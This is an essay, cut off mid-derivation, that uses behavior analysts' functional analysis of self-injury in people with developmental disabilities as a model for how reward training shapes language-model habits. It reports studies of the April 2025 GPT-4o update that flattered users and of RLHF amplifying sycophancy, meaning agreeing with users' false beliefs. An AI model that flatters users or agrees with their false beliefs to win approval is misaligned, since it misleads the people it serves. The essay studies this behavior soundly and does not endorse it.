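# Functional analysis of behavior by reinforcement history as a model for AI systems shaped by reward

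## The terms of reinforcement and of reward training

Functional analysis is an experimental method for finding the consequence that keeps a behavior going. It comes from applied behavior analysis, a branch of psychology that uses the principles of learning to change behavior in clinics, schools and homes. Practitioners use it mostly to study self-injury, aggression and disruption in people with developmental disabilities. They can often find out what a behavior is "for" without asking what the person wants. Companies that build AI language models score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This looks similar to the way consequences keep a person's behavior going, so a model's habits might be explained in the same way.

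Suppose a boy hits his head during lessons, the teacher puts the work away each time, and over some weeks he does it more often. "He hits his head because it has stopped lessons before" is a claim about the past, that hitting his head stopped lessons and this made him more likely to do it again. "He hits his head because he wants the lesson to stop" is a claim about his present state of mind, including his expectation that hitting his head will end the lesson. Either claim can be true without the other. Repeatedly stopping lessons might raise the rate of hitting in a child who has never connected the two, and a child with no such history might hit himself for the first time because he has watched a classmate get out of arithmetic that way.

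A chatbot's flattery can be described in the same two ways. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fed their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. The model may therefore have flattered users because flattering answers had scored well, which is a function claim. Saying that it flattered them because it wanted approval is a *goal attribution*, the claim that a system represents an outcome and acts as it does because it expects the action to bring that outcome about. The difference matters in practice because a system that pursues approval may find other ways to get it once flattery stops working. The remaining question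 is whether a history of reinforcement justifies saying that a model's behavior has a purpose without attributing a goal to the model.

### Consequences that change behavior

*Operant behavior* is behavior whose future frequency depends on the consequences it has had. A standard demonstration uses a hungry pigeon and a food tray. The experimenter picks a height that the bird's head seldom reaches and opens the tray briefly whenever the bird raises its head above that height. Within a minute or two, the bird hardly ever lowers its head below it. The rule that ties food to head height is the *contingency*. The food is a *reinforcer*, a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. It changes how often movements of that class occur later, not the movement the bird has already made.

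An event reinforces a behavior if it makes the behavior more frequent, whether or not the event is pleasant. To find out whether it does, someone has to make the event follow the behavior and measure how often the behavior occurs. This test may show that a scolding reinforces a behavior and a gold star does not. Because reinforcement is defined by its effect, "he hits because attention is reinforcing" explains nothing by itself, since "reinforcing" only restates that the hitting increased. The explanation is the particular history, in which attention followed hitting many times and the hitting became more frequent.

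Reinforcement is *positive* when the consequence adds something. The review article *Functional analysis* (2023) traces the first experimental case of this in self-injury to Lovaas and colleagues, who worked in 1965 with a nine-year-old girl with schizophrenia. She hurt herself more when an adult responded to the self-injury with a sympathetic comment and less once the comments stopped, so the comments were reinforcing it.

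*Negative* reinforcement makes a behavior more frequent by removing or preventing something. People often confuse it with punishment, which makes a behavior less frequent. In 1976, Carr and colleagues studied a boy who injured himself at high rates when adults gave him instructions, and far less when they asked nothing of him. They then tested two remarks. His self-injury fell after "Okay, let's go", which had usually announced the end of instructions, but stayed high after "The sky is blue". This is good but indirect evidence that escape from instructions reinforced the self-injury, because Carr's team varied what came before the behavior and did not change its consequences.

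With *automatic* reinforcement, the behavior produces its own consequence, and no one else needs to be present. In 1978, Rincover removed the sensations that repetitive self-stimulation produced, and the self-stimulation fell markedly. It rose again when he restored them. Relief can also reinforce behavior automatically. *Functional Analysis of Problem Behavior* (2016), a set of teaching slides by Iwata, the psychologist most responsible for the modern method, lists behavior that eases the person's own pain as an example.

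*Extinction* means both withholding the reinforcer that has maintained a behavior and the decline in the behavior that follows. Lovaas and Simmons showed it in 1969 with two children whose self-injury had depended on attention. The children stopped injuring themselves when they were left alone with no one to respond. Extinction differs from forgetting because the behavior has to occur and go unreinforced before it declines, and time alone has little effect. Pigeons have still responded many times six years after their last reinforcement.

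Two more terms concern what comes before the behavior. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and receives food, which makes it more likely to press again when it is hungry and the light is on. The light is a *discriminative stimulus*, a cue that a reinforcer is available. Food deprivation is an *establishing operation*, a condition that changes a reinforcer's strength. Edwards, Lotfizadeh and Poling argue in *Motivating Operations and Stimulus Control* that the two work together more closely than textbooks suggest. For example, a rat may have earned food by pressing a lever when a light flashes and by pulling a chain when a tone sounds. An observer who knows only that the rat is hungry can't predict which it will do. Hunger strengthens the effect of both cues, and the rat's action depends on which cue is present. So a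 behavior can disappear for a while because the cue is missing or the animal has just eaten, even though its reinforcement history hasn't changed.

### Why form does not settle function

Behavior analysts call the form of a behavior its *topography*, which includes which hand is used, how hard, and how often. A clinician cannot tell from the topography what to do. In the 1982 study that founded the modern method, Iwata and colleagues tested nine children and adolescents with developmental disabilities who injured themselves. Attention appeared to maintain the self-injury in some of them, escape from demands in others, and the sensations of the act itself in still others. Neither the frequency nor the severity of the self-injury was significantly related to its function.

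A clinician who chooses a treatment by the form of a behavior can therefore do harm. In planned ignoring, a common procedure, adults do not respond to the behavior. This is extinction if attention has maintained the behavior. But if escape has maintained it, Iwata points out, an adult who turns away ends the lesson, which reinforces the behavior.

A child's problem behavior may also have more than one function. *Effectiveness of a Brief Functional Analysis and Functional Communication Training* describes a boy, Daniel, whose problem behavior occurred about ten times a session when he faced tasks and about five times when adults withheld attention. Another child in the study, Sasmita, averaged six instances in the task sessions and none in the attention sessions.

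Different acts can also have the same function. Edwards and colleagues imagine a boy who asks his American uncle for "chips" and his British aunt for "crisps", and gets the same snack from both. In their clinical example, a client learns to ask politely for attention in weekly sessions with a graduate student, but may well go back to self-injury with a staff member who has always responded to it. Good and bad behavior can thus belong to the same class. *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses* describes an adolescent, Danny, whose dishwashing and friendly manners produced the same attention and favorite items as his aggression and property destruction. The evidence came from interviews, questionnaires and observation, without an experiment, so the shared function is only a reasonable interpretation.

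The form of a behavior can still be a clue to what reinforces it. *Stimulus Control Procedure for Reducing Vocal Stereotypies in an Autistic Child* cites an earlier review in which more than 90 percent of published functional analyses of stereotypy (repetitive movements or sounds) pointed to automatic reinforcement. A clinician who sees hand-flapping can therefore guess that it is automatically reinforced, but the guess may be wrong for a particular child.

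### Two meanings of "function"

Behavior analysts use the word "function" in two senses, which causes confusion. In the mathematical sense, a behavior is a function of a variable if it changes when the variable changes, written Y = f(X). *The Broken Achilles Heel of Behavior Therapy* points out that this formula shows that two things vary together, but not why. X and Y must also be measured separately. A therapist who diagnoses depression from a negative self-image, for example, is reasoning in a circle if they then attribute the depression to that self-image.

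In the everyday sense, a function is what something is for. *A Contextual Behavioral Account of Culture* gives the example of nodding one's head, which functions to keep a speaker talking. Specialists switch without comment between this sense and the mathematical one, in which one variable depends on others. In a lecture, Iwata (2010) described functional analysis on one slide as identifying "uses or purpose" and on the next as a search for "the variables of which behavior is a function".

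Fryling and Hayes (2011), in *The Concept of Function in the Analysis of Behavior*, think confusion over the word "function" is seriously damaging. They note that B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who founded the study of operant behavior, introduced the word to replace old talk of cause and effect, but then used "functional" and "causal" as synonyms, and that the word also took on its ordinary sense of usefulness. They would use "function" only for observed relations, so a behavior would not "have" a function.

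Their diagnosis seems right, but their remedy seems too strict. Suppose the boy hits his head more on days after he has slept badly. His hitting is then a function of sleep in the mathematical sense, but nobody would say that he hits his head *for* bad sleep. What the hitting is for must at least be an effect of the hitting, and that effect must have kept the hitting going. We can therefore define the *function* of a behavior as the effect of it that explains, through reinforcement, why the behavior occurs. Philosophers have long argued over whether such a history is enough to make anything "for" something, but the definition at least makes clear what an analyst has to show.

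Skinner went further and held that such a history was all there is to purpose. In Chapter 4 of *About Behaviorism*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he called operant behavior "the very field of purpose and intention". On his view, when we say that a man is walking down the street in order to mail a letter, we are referring indirectly to the consequences that such walks have had. The philosophical study *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (2022) compares this claim with an account of how people ordinarily attribute goals and finds only "fairly restricted" support for it.

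One reason for doubt is that wanting, as people ordinarily understand it, involves more than a history of reinforcement. The man with the letter will stay home if a neighbor tells him that the mailbox is gone, even though none of his walks has ever failed. Someone who attributes a goal to him would predict this, but someone who knows only that his past walks succeeded has no particular reason to, unless the man also has a relevant history with neighbors and their warnings. Skinner would have looked for that history. His critics reply that behaviorists too often assume it exists without having found it.

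### How a language model gets its habits

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which a program adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers then train the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a *rollout*, which is a response to a prompt or a longer episode of work. A *grader* scores the rollout. The grader may be a person, a test suite that checks code, or a *reward model*, which is a second model trained to predict people's preferences. The training program then changes the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, which is how OpenAI describes its own procedure.

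This process changes the *policy*, the model's probabilities of producing each output given each input, usually written π(y | x) for response y to prompt x. The likeness to the pigeon is clear enough that popular accounts such as Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* begin with Skinner's boxes. In this comparison, the contingency is the rule by which scores depend on responses. Reward is only a candidate reinforcer until someone shows that it made a particular behavior more frequent. A habit may have come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples, in which case a history of reward does not explain its origin.

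For flattery there is a precise statement of what the history has to contain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training on a reward learned from human comparisons. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "sycophancy" for agreeing with users when they are wrong.) They take a prompt that carries a false belief and divide the original model's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct. When optimization is weak, they prove, agreement becomes more frequent on that prompt if

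average reward of agreeing responses > average reward of correcting responses.

Under stronger optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can matter more than the averages. The proof requires a policy and a reward but no premise about what the model wants.

Whether real graders meet the condition has to be measured, and the evidence for the usual account, that models learn to flatter because people like flattery, is shaky. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgments between pairs of responses. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three collections the most common result was a tie. The averages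 also hid differences between groups of raters. When a user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for another collection, Community Alignment, favored the less validating one by 2.3.

In a behavior analyst's terms, responses with the same topography met different contingencies. Agreement with a user who is right looks much like agreement with a user who is wrong, and a grader that rewards the first for its accuracy may strengthen both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. Their evidence for an effect of automated graders is firmer. They trained a small model for 1,000 steps under scoring instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with versions trained under instructions that played down the same values. Inappropriate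 agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions stressed those values. They had chosen the values because they seemed likely to lead an automated grader to favor agreement. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Once a company releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed until the next update. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Between updates, the model is rather like the pigeon away from its box, because users' praise or scolding doesn't alter the policy unless the company later trains on their ratings. OpenAI responded to the flattery of April 2025 by first rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which changed the cues but not the weights. It then restored an earlier version of the model, which had a different training history. Neither step was extinction, and neither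 could show that the thumbs-up signal had produced the flattery. OpenAI tentatively suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

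## Finding the function of a person's problem behavior by experiment

A functional analysis usually starts with a complaint, such as a teacher saying that a boy "gets violent with himself when he's upset". The analyst then has to define the behavior so that two observers would record it the same way. Roane, Lerman and colleagues (1999), in *Within-Session Patterns of Responding during Functional Analyses*, defined one nine-year-old's aggression as hitting, pinching or pushing the therapist, and a young woman's screaming as any vocalization above conversation level except laughter. They timed the screaming instead of counting it. A second observer independently recorded 62 percent of the sessions. When the team compared the two records in ten-second intervals, average agreement on each participant's behavior ranged from 88 to 100 percent.

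Clinicians should also rule out medical causes, such as a child's earache, before they test anything. Brown, Helvey and colleagues (2025) advise this in *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations*, a guide for clinicians new to the method.

### Hypotheses from interviews and observation

The analyst then needs some idea of what the behavior gets the person. Parents, teachers and care staff can answer questions or fill in a questionnaire. Iwata considers these methods simple and free of risk but unreliable, since informants rely on memory and the analyst never sees the behavior. Alternatively, an observer can write down what happens just before and after each episode and look for patterns.

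Watching produces a better record, but it can still mislead. Most teachers who see a child hit his head will say something to him, so the observer will write "attention" after nearly every blow, even if attention has no effect on the hitting. The lesson may stop after only one blow in five, yet those breaks may be what keeps him hitting. To find out which consequence matters, someone has to change one and see whether the behavior changes. *A systematic review of the correspondence between descriptive assessment and functional analysis* (2023) notes that observation and experiment agreed closely in some studies and poorly in others.

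Specialists disagree about how much time to spend on this stage. Iwata would interview the family, skip the formal observation, and spend a few minutes learning how to interact with the client. He thinks a clinician learns less from half an hour of watching than from seeing what the client does when an adult ignores him or gives him work. Brown and colleagues keep both interviews and observation, but only to help design the experiment, for example to choose which tasks the adult should present. Both sides would go on to run the experiment, but many practitioners stop at this stage. In the surveys that Brown and colleagues cite, only a minority of certified behavior analysts said they ran functional analyses to plan treatment.

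### The test and control conditions

In the 1982 study by Iwata and colleagues (reprinted in 1994), nine participants each went through four conditions, which alternated in 15-minute sessions over several days. The review article *Functional analysis* describes the procedure in detail.

| Condition | What the adult does | What follows self-injury | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Tells the child to play with some toys, then turns to other work | A disapproving remark and a brief touch | Attention reinforces it |
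| Demand | Presents learning tasks that the child finds hard, with prompts and praise | The adult stops the task and turns away for 30 seconds | Escape reinforces it |
| Alone | Leaves the child in an empty room | Nothing from anyone | The behavior supplies its own reinforcer |
| Play | Provides toys, asks for nothing, and gives praise and touch every 30 seconds unless the child is hurting himself | The adult ignores it | Nothing specific, since this is the control |

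In the attention condition, the adult withholds attention, which makes it more valuable (an establishing operation), and gives it only after self-injury (the contingency). The demand condition likewise uses work to make a break valuable and gives one after self-injury. In the play condition, the child has company, toys and nothing to escape from, which weakens all of these motives, and hurting himself changes nothing. Iwata's protocol also gives the attention, demand and play conditions their own cues so that the person can tell which rule applies.

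Analysts alternate the conditions because a person's behavior drifts for reasons unrelated to the test. If a boy had all his play sessions on Monday and all his demand sessions on Thursday, a bad Wednesday night could produce the whole difference. In the usual *multielement* design, the conditions rotate from session to session, so a bad night should raise his rate in all of them. Analysts also compare each person with himself, because an average over many children would hide that one hits for attention and another to escape demands. In the 1982 study, six of the nine participants injured themselves consistently more in one particular condition.

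Later analysts shortened the sessions and often added a *tangible* condition, in which the adult takes away a favorite item and briefly gives it back after the problem behavior. In the most recent large review, ten-minute sessions were the most common, followed by five-minute sessions.

### Reading the results

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the boy who hits his head during lessons goes through five ten-minute sessions of each condition, with these average rates.

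| Condition | Blows per minute |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3 |
| Demand | 4.1 |
| Alone | 0.2 |
| Play | 0.1 |

He hit himself about 41 times in a typical demand session and once in a typical play session. He rarely hit himself in the attention condition, even though each blow would have brought an adult's attention. He could feel the blows in all four conditions, including the empty room, so the sensation is unlikely to be what keeps him hitting. A break from work was available only in the demand condition, which suggests that escape reinforces the hitting.

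The averages alone would not justify that reading. Five demand sessions at 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 and 20.0 blows per minute also average 4.1, but one extreme session would not establish a function. Analysts therefore plot every session and look for a demand line that stays above the others. They judge the graph mostly by eye. *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* reports that certified analysts did not detect functions consistently and that the graph's complexity may have affected them. A review that Brown and colleagues cite found that written rules for judging the graph as sessions accumulate cut the number of sessions needed by 4 to 35 percent, depending on the type of analysis.

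A clear graph also doesn't prove that the boy hits himself to escape work. Unlike the play condition, the demand condition both includes hard work and lets him end it by hitting himself. The work might upset him so much that he hits himself whatever happens next. To rule this out, an experimenter has to give him the same work without letting him end it by hitting himself.

### Treatment as a further test

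If the boy's teacher ignores the hitting and waits for him to calm down, the lesson stops, so hitting still gets him a break. For this boy, extinction means that the teacher continues the lesson and her prompts while he hits. The same procedure might be a mistake with a child who hits for attention, because the continued prompts give him attention.

*What Makes Extinction Work* (Iwata, Pace, Cowdery and colleagues, 1994) tested this reasoning with three children who banged their heads. Assessments indicated that attention maintained the banging in one child, escape from educational tasks in another, and the sensation it produced in the third. The researchers then compared three versions of extinction, which withheld attention, escape or sensation, and gave each child at least two of them. Head banging fell only when the version used withheld the reinforcer identified in that child's assessment.

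This is stronger evidence than a successful treatment alone. A large enough reward for good behavior can suppress a bad habit whose function nobody knows. According to *Functional analysis*, early practitioners of "behavior modification" often succeeded this way, because their powerful rewards and punishments overrode whatever had been maintaining the behavior. Such an override makes it much harder to explain why one form of extinction fails and another works in the same child.

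Iwata groups the treatments that follow from a functional analysis by what they change. For the boy in the example, the teacher could schedule regular breaks whether or not he hits, which would make escape less valuable to him. She could continue the lesson when he hits. Or she could teach him another way to get a break, such as handing her a card. Clinicians call this last approach *functional communication training*.

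In one of Iwata's cases, Henry, a three-year-old with no productive language, was treated for head banging by changing how he got attention. At first the therapist gave him attention continuously and ignored the head banging. Then she gave him less unearned attention and taught him to wave his hand, which got him attention and a snack. Finally she dropped the snack and lengthened the interval before a wave would be rewarded from 30 seconds to four minutes. She had to do this gradually because waving competed with head banging. Iwata warns against requiring ever more responses for each reward, because a child who has to wave many times for one reward may go back to banging his head.

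Functional communication training depends heavily on functional analysis. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, a review of how therapists teach people to make requests, reports that 97.2 percent of applications included an experimental analysis. Therapists used the training most often when favorite items (38.8 percent) or escape (34.4 percent) maintained the behavior, and almost never when the reinforcement was automatic (0.8 percent). This makes sense because a child cannot easily ask an adult for the sensation of hitting his own head, as he could for a break.

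### What the analyses have found

*The functions of self-injurious behavior* (Iwata, Pace, Dorsey and colleagues, 1994) reports functional analyses of self-injury in 152 people with developmental disabilities, conducted over 11 years in about 4,000 sessions. The average person needed 26 sessions, totaling six and a half hours.

| What maintained the self-injury | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant events | 58 | 38.1% |
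| Attention, food or materials | 40 | 26.3% |
| Automatic reinforcement | 39 | 25.7% |
| More than one variable | 8 | 5.3% |
| Results that could not be interpreted | 7 | 4.6% |

These numbers are evidence against using a single treatment for all self-injury. Telling all 152 families to ignore the behavior would have risked reinforcing it in more than a third of them.

*Functional analysis of problem behavior: A 40-year review* (Melanson and Fahmie, 2023) collected 1,333 outcomes from 326 studies published between June 2012 and May 2022. The studies covered self-injury, aggression, disruption and other behaviors. In 91.1 percent of the outcomes, the level of problem behavior clearly differed in at least one condition. Among cases with an identified function, 61.0 percent had a single function, most often escape, and 39.0 percent had multiple functions. The share with multiple functions was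 about 14 percent in an earlier review of studies up to 2000, and 24.3 percent in the next review, which ran to 2012.

Research methods have changed since the 1990s, while people's behavior has probably not grown so much more complicated. In nearly half of the recent analyses, researchers counted several behaviors together, so a child who screamed for attention and threw things to escape would be recorded as one case with two functions. Researchers also test for favorite items more often now, and some deliver several reinforcers in the same test.

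The published success rate also overstates how often the method works, because researchers seldom write up inconclusive analyses. Brown and colleagues cite two large reviews that included every case a clinic had seen. The analyses identified no function in 6.7 percent of cases in one review and 17.9 percent in the other.

### How a functional analysis goes wrong

The most visible failure is a flat graph, in which no condition differs clearly from the control. If the behavior is rare in every condition, the sessions may be too short. Brown and colleagues mention researchers who extended a session to eight hours. The test may also lack the consequence that reinforces the behavior. Iwata describes Michael, a 38-year-old man with autism who bit himself, reportedly during transitions between activities. In a transition, one activity ends, the person may have to move, and another activity begins.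 Iwata's team tested these parts separately, using activities Michael liked and activities he avoided. The standard four conditions include no such tests. "Attention" can also be too broad a category. *Functional analysis* cites a classroom study in which disruptive behavior was more sensitive to attention from classmates than from adults, so a test with only an adult in the room could have missed this effect.

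A graph can also be flat because the behavior is frequent in every condition. This may happen because the person can't tell the conditions apart, or because the effects of one session carry over into the next. Roane and colleagues saw something like this at first with Ralph, the nine-year-old who hit, pinched and pushed. His aggression began high in three of the test conditions, then fell in all but the one where aggression got him his favorite items back. The results would have been unclear if the test had stopped after a few sessions.

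To learn more from each session, they also compared how often the behavior occurred while the person had the suspected reinforcer and while he did not. If escape maintains the invented boy's hitting, he should hit during the work and stop during the breaks. Suppose that in one demand session he hits 39 times in six minutes of work and twice in four minutes of breaks. His rate is then 6.5 blows per minute during work and 0.5 during breaks. Ralph was more aggressive without his favorite items than with them in all six sessions of that test. In the escape test he was aggressive only in the first session, and more so during the breaks than during the instructions, which is the opposite of what would be expected if escape maintained his aggression.

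When a functional analysis gives unclear results, simplifying the experiment seems to help most. Iwata summarizes a study of 82 such analyses in which clinicians had tried various changes. The most effective was comparing just one test condition with the control, or running a long series of sessions with the person alone. The next most effective was separating behaviors that the clinicians had counted together. Changing the location or the materials helped least.

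When a behavior has several functions, its rate stays above the control in two or more conditions. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* describes Erica, whose rate of destructive behavior was clearly high when it got her favorite items back but varied widely between sessions in the escape condition. Her therapists then compared only the escape and play conditions, and the rates still varied. When they alternated blocks of escape sessions with blocks of play sessions, the rates were higher in escape. They treated the two functions separately. Treating only the first would have left her with a reason to keep breaking things during lessons.

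Automatic reinforcement poses a subtler problem because analysts often infer it by elimination. In the attention and demand conditions, an adult delivers the suspected reinforcer, but in the alone condition nobody delivers or withholds anything. If the behavior continues there, the analyst infers that it must supply its own reward. In the 1994 series, Iwata and colleagues counted "uniformly high responding" among their interpretable results, presumably as automatic reinforcement in most such cases. But a person who can't tell the conditions apart may also respond at a high rate in all of them.

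Several alone sessions in a row are a better check. Behavior that depends on other people should fade when nobody responds, though perhaps not in the first session, while behavior that supplies its own reinforcer should persist. Roane and colleagues describe an earlier four-step procedure that included such a series and produced a clear result for 17 of 20 people. However, persistence only rules out social reinforcers. To show that a particular sensation maintains the behavior, an experimenter has to block the sensation, as Rincover did in 1978, and see the behavior decrease.

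The most important failure for the logic of the method is that the test itself can create a function. An analyst who gives a child a tablet computer every time he bites his hand may teach him that biting produces tablets. The graph will then correctly show that tablets reinforce the biting, although they played no part in it before the test. Brown and colleagues call this an *iatrogenic effect*, the medical term for harm caused by a procedure. Researchers have found it in attention, escape and tangible conditions, most often in tangible ones, and behavior with automatic reinforcement may be especially prone to it. The most likely sign is a rate of problem behavior that starts near the control rate and climbs from session to session in a condition that nobody at home had mentioned. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend checking for automatic reinforcement before any social test, and including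 a tangible condition only if interviews or observation suggest one.

### The dispute over combined tests

Gregory Hanley, a behavior analyst who had co-written the first large review of the method, came to think that the standard conditions were too generic. At home, a child's outburst may end the chore, bring his mother over and get him his toy back all at once. Testing these consequences separately may never reproduce the combination that maintains the behavior. Hanley's alternative is the *interview-informed synthesized contingency analysis*. The analyst asks the caregivers open-ended questions, watches the child briefly, and then builds one test that delivers everything the caregivers described after each problem behavior. In the control, the child gets the same things continuously, regardless of behavior. Test and control therefore differ only in whether the reinforcers depend on the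 behavior, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one between demand and play.

*Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* describes a girl, Farah, who injured herself in every condition of a standard analysis, including the control. Her caregiver reported that several things usually happened together at home, so the clinicians combined them. They also replaced the standard reprimand with picking Farah up and soothing her, which she seemed to prefer.

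A 2020 review by Coffey and colleagues, summarized in *Functional analysis*, covered 17 studies of the method with 89 participants. The whole assessment took a median of about 75 minutes. All the studies that went on to treatment reported that problem behavior fell by about 90 percent or more, and half reported that it disappeared. But only a fifth of the studies checked whether the improvement lasted, and 11 of the 17 came from researchers connected with Hanley's laboratory. More recently, *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment* reports that three autistic children eventually stopped their dangerous behavior after treatment guided by such an analysis.

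Fisher, Greer, Romani and colleagues (2016), in *Comparisons of synthesized and individual reinforcement contingencies during functional analysis*, ran Hanley's combined test and a traditional analysis with the same people. They mainly worried that the combined test would implicate reinforcers that did not maintain the behavior. A later series of 12 people supported this concern. Separate tests were enough to identify what maintained the behavior in 11 of them. An interview-informed test produced about as many errors as one that combined three common reinforcers.

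Hanley's central assumption, that reinforcers often work only in combination, also has little support. Brown and colleagues cite a reanalysis of published data in which McCabe and colleagues looked for such interactions in several ways and rarely found any. Brown and colleagues add that combined tests are much more likely than separate ones to teach the person a new function for the behavior.

Retzlaff (2018), in *A Translational Evaluation of Potential Iatrogenic Effects of Single and Combined Contingencies*, points out that earlier researchers could not be sure of the true function of a participant's behavior. This affects the comparisons on both sides, because when the two methods disagreed, researchers had no independent answer to check them against.

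The good treatment results don't show that a combined test identifies the function of a behavior, either. Suppose the invented boy takes a combined test in which each blow brings both a break and attention. He will hit often in the test and rarely in the control. A child who hits only for attention would show the same pattern, and so would one who hits only when it brings both. Giving a break and attention for a polite request could work for all three. Brown and colleagues describe combined tests as poor at identifying individual reinforcers but good at predicting treatment success. They advise testing reinforcers separately and combining them only if that fails. This seems right for anyone who wants to know what a behavior is for, though a family with a child in danger may reasonably care more about the 75 minutes.

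### Ethical objections

In a functional analysis, practitioners deliberately create the conditions in which someone hurts himself, then reward him for it. In one survey cited by Brown and colleagues, 42 percent of certified behavior analysts agreed that the procedure is inherently risky. Supporters of a gentler version have argued that repeatedly provoking dangerous behavior conflicts with trauma-informed care, which aims to avoid repeating or adding to a person's distressing experiences.

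Iwata defends the test conditions as ordinary, since adults ignore children and set them work every day. He compares the analysis to the patch test that a dermatologist uses to find an allergy. Kahng and colleagues found that injuries during functional analyses were generally less frequent and less severe than those the same kind of behavior caused outside them. Those analyses had trained staff, padding and rules for stopping, so the finding is weak evidence about the safety of an analysis that an inexperienced person runs at home.

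Analysts can also provoke less of the behavior. In a *latency* analysis, the session ends at the first response, and the analyst measures how many seconds it took. Iwata reports that this agreed with the full analysis for nine people out of ten. One of them, Rachel, was aggressive 5 times in the latency analysis and 108 times in the full one. Analysts can instead reward a milder behavior that reliably comes before the dangerous one. In one study, this identified the same function in all four people, with less of the dangerous behavior.

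Another objection is that a parent, teacher or institution usually decides that the behavior is a problem and asks for the analysis, and the experiment starts from their description of it. Even if the experiment shows that hand-flapping supplies its own reinforcer, it doesn't show that anyone should stop the hand-flapping. Brown and colleagues tell clinicians to involve clients in that decision, which is hard when the client does not speak. The review *Self-reported explanations for self-injury by people with intellectual disabilities* notes that researchers commonly ask people in the general population about their self-injury but have seldom asked people with intellectual disabilities about theirs.

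### What maintains a behavior and what started it

The same review repeats a criticism that Fahmy and Jones made some 30 years earlier, that biological and behavioral models may explain how self-injury persists but "cannot explain the origin of the behaviour". This is plainly true of the functional analysis. Suppose the invented boy first hit his head because he had an ear infection. The infection cleared up in two weeks, but by then his teacher had stopped a dozen lessons to comfort him. Months later he hits himself 4.1 times a minute in the demand condition. His graph would look the same if he had copied a classmate or had first struck his head by accident. Iwata and colleagues wrote in 1982 that it remained to be seen whether their method would help anyone understand the etiology, or causes, of self-injury.

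Clinicians can often accept this limit, because they treat the reinforcer that operates now. The experiment shows that escape *can* reinforce the boy's hitting, but not that it *had* done so before he came to the clinic. A boy whose hitting was first reinforced in the clinic could end up with the same graph as one whose hitting had been stopping lessons for years. To explain the behavior by its history, the analyst also needs evidence that lessons stopped when the boy hit himself at school. Interviews and observation are poor guides to which consequence matters, but they are the right kind of evidence for whether a consequence occurred. Researchers who retrain an AI model with and without a suspected reward likewise have to ask both whether the reward can reinforce the behavior and whether it did so in the original training.

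## Whether reward training selects behavior by its consequences

Researchers who retrain a model to see how a reward affects a habit assume that training lets consequences change behavior. Clinicians can make the same assumption about their clients because a century of experiments supports it. The assumption is less straightforward for a language model, which gets many of its habits by imitating text, regardless of their consequences.

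### Variation, consequence and retention

In *Selection by consequences* (1984, reprinted from 1981), Skinner argued that reinforcement is a second kind of selection, alongside natural selection. Responses with reinforcing consequences become more common in an individual, just as traits that help an organism reproduce become more common in a species. He thought that such selection occurs "only in living things, or in machines made by living things".

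*Behavioral Selection by Consequences* (Moore, 2017) divides selection into three steps. First, there must be variation, such as differences in beaks within a population of birds. Second, the variants must fare differently. If the climate changes and only one kind of seed remains, birds whose beaks can crack it are more likely to survive. Third, the successful variants must recur more often, as they do when the surviving birds breed. Similarly, a rat in a box does various things, some of which produce food, and it later does those more often.

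Reinforcement learning has all three steps of selection. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, they receive different scores, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Selection only requires that a variant's effects change how often it recurs, so it can occur even though nothing copies an answer the way a cell copies a gene.

Supervised fine-tuning lacks the first two steps. Developers choose responses in advance, and the program makes those responses more likely without trying them out. A habit that a model acquires this way has no function in the sense defined earlier, even if it turns out to be useful.

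In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) argues that reinforcement does not work as Skinner thought, even in animals. Skinner held that a reinforcer strengthens whatever response it happens to follow. Baum replies that a person watching television when a pizza arrives does not become more inclined to watch television. He also cites experiments in which a hungry pigeon received food every 12 seconds regardless of what it did. Early in each interval the bird approached the window wall and flapped its wings, but it stopped doing both before the food came, so the food could hardly have strengthened these movements, which it never closely followed.

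Baum proposes that food *induces* activities related to food. Raccoons that had to handle coins to earn food, for instance, began to clean the coins as if they were food. A contingency then changes how the animal divides its time, and more time at the lever leaves less for everything else. Baum accepts that rats press a lever more when pressing produces food, but he disputes the explanation. His objection leaves functional analysis intact, since an analyst only has to show that the contingency changes the behavior.

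The objection is even weaker against AI training, because language models fit Skinner's account better than pigeons do in one respect. Whether food strengthens a pigeon's preceding response is an empirical question, but a reinforcement learning program strengthens high-scoring responses because its programmers wrote it to do so. It also strengthens accidental features of those responses.

### What a single update does

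Most reinforcement learning for language models uses *policy gradient* methods, which estimate how each change to the model would affect its average reward and then change it in the direction of improvement. The simplest case is a single prompt with n possible behaviors. The model gives each behavior a number called a *logit*, written z, and a formula called the *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

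π_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

If r_k is the reward for behavior k, the average reward is

r̄ = π_1 r_1 + … + π_n r_n

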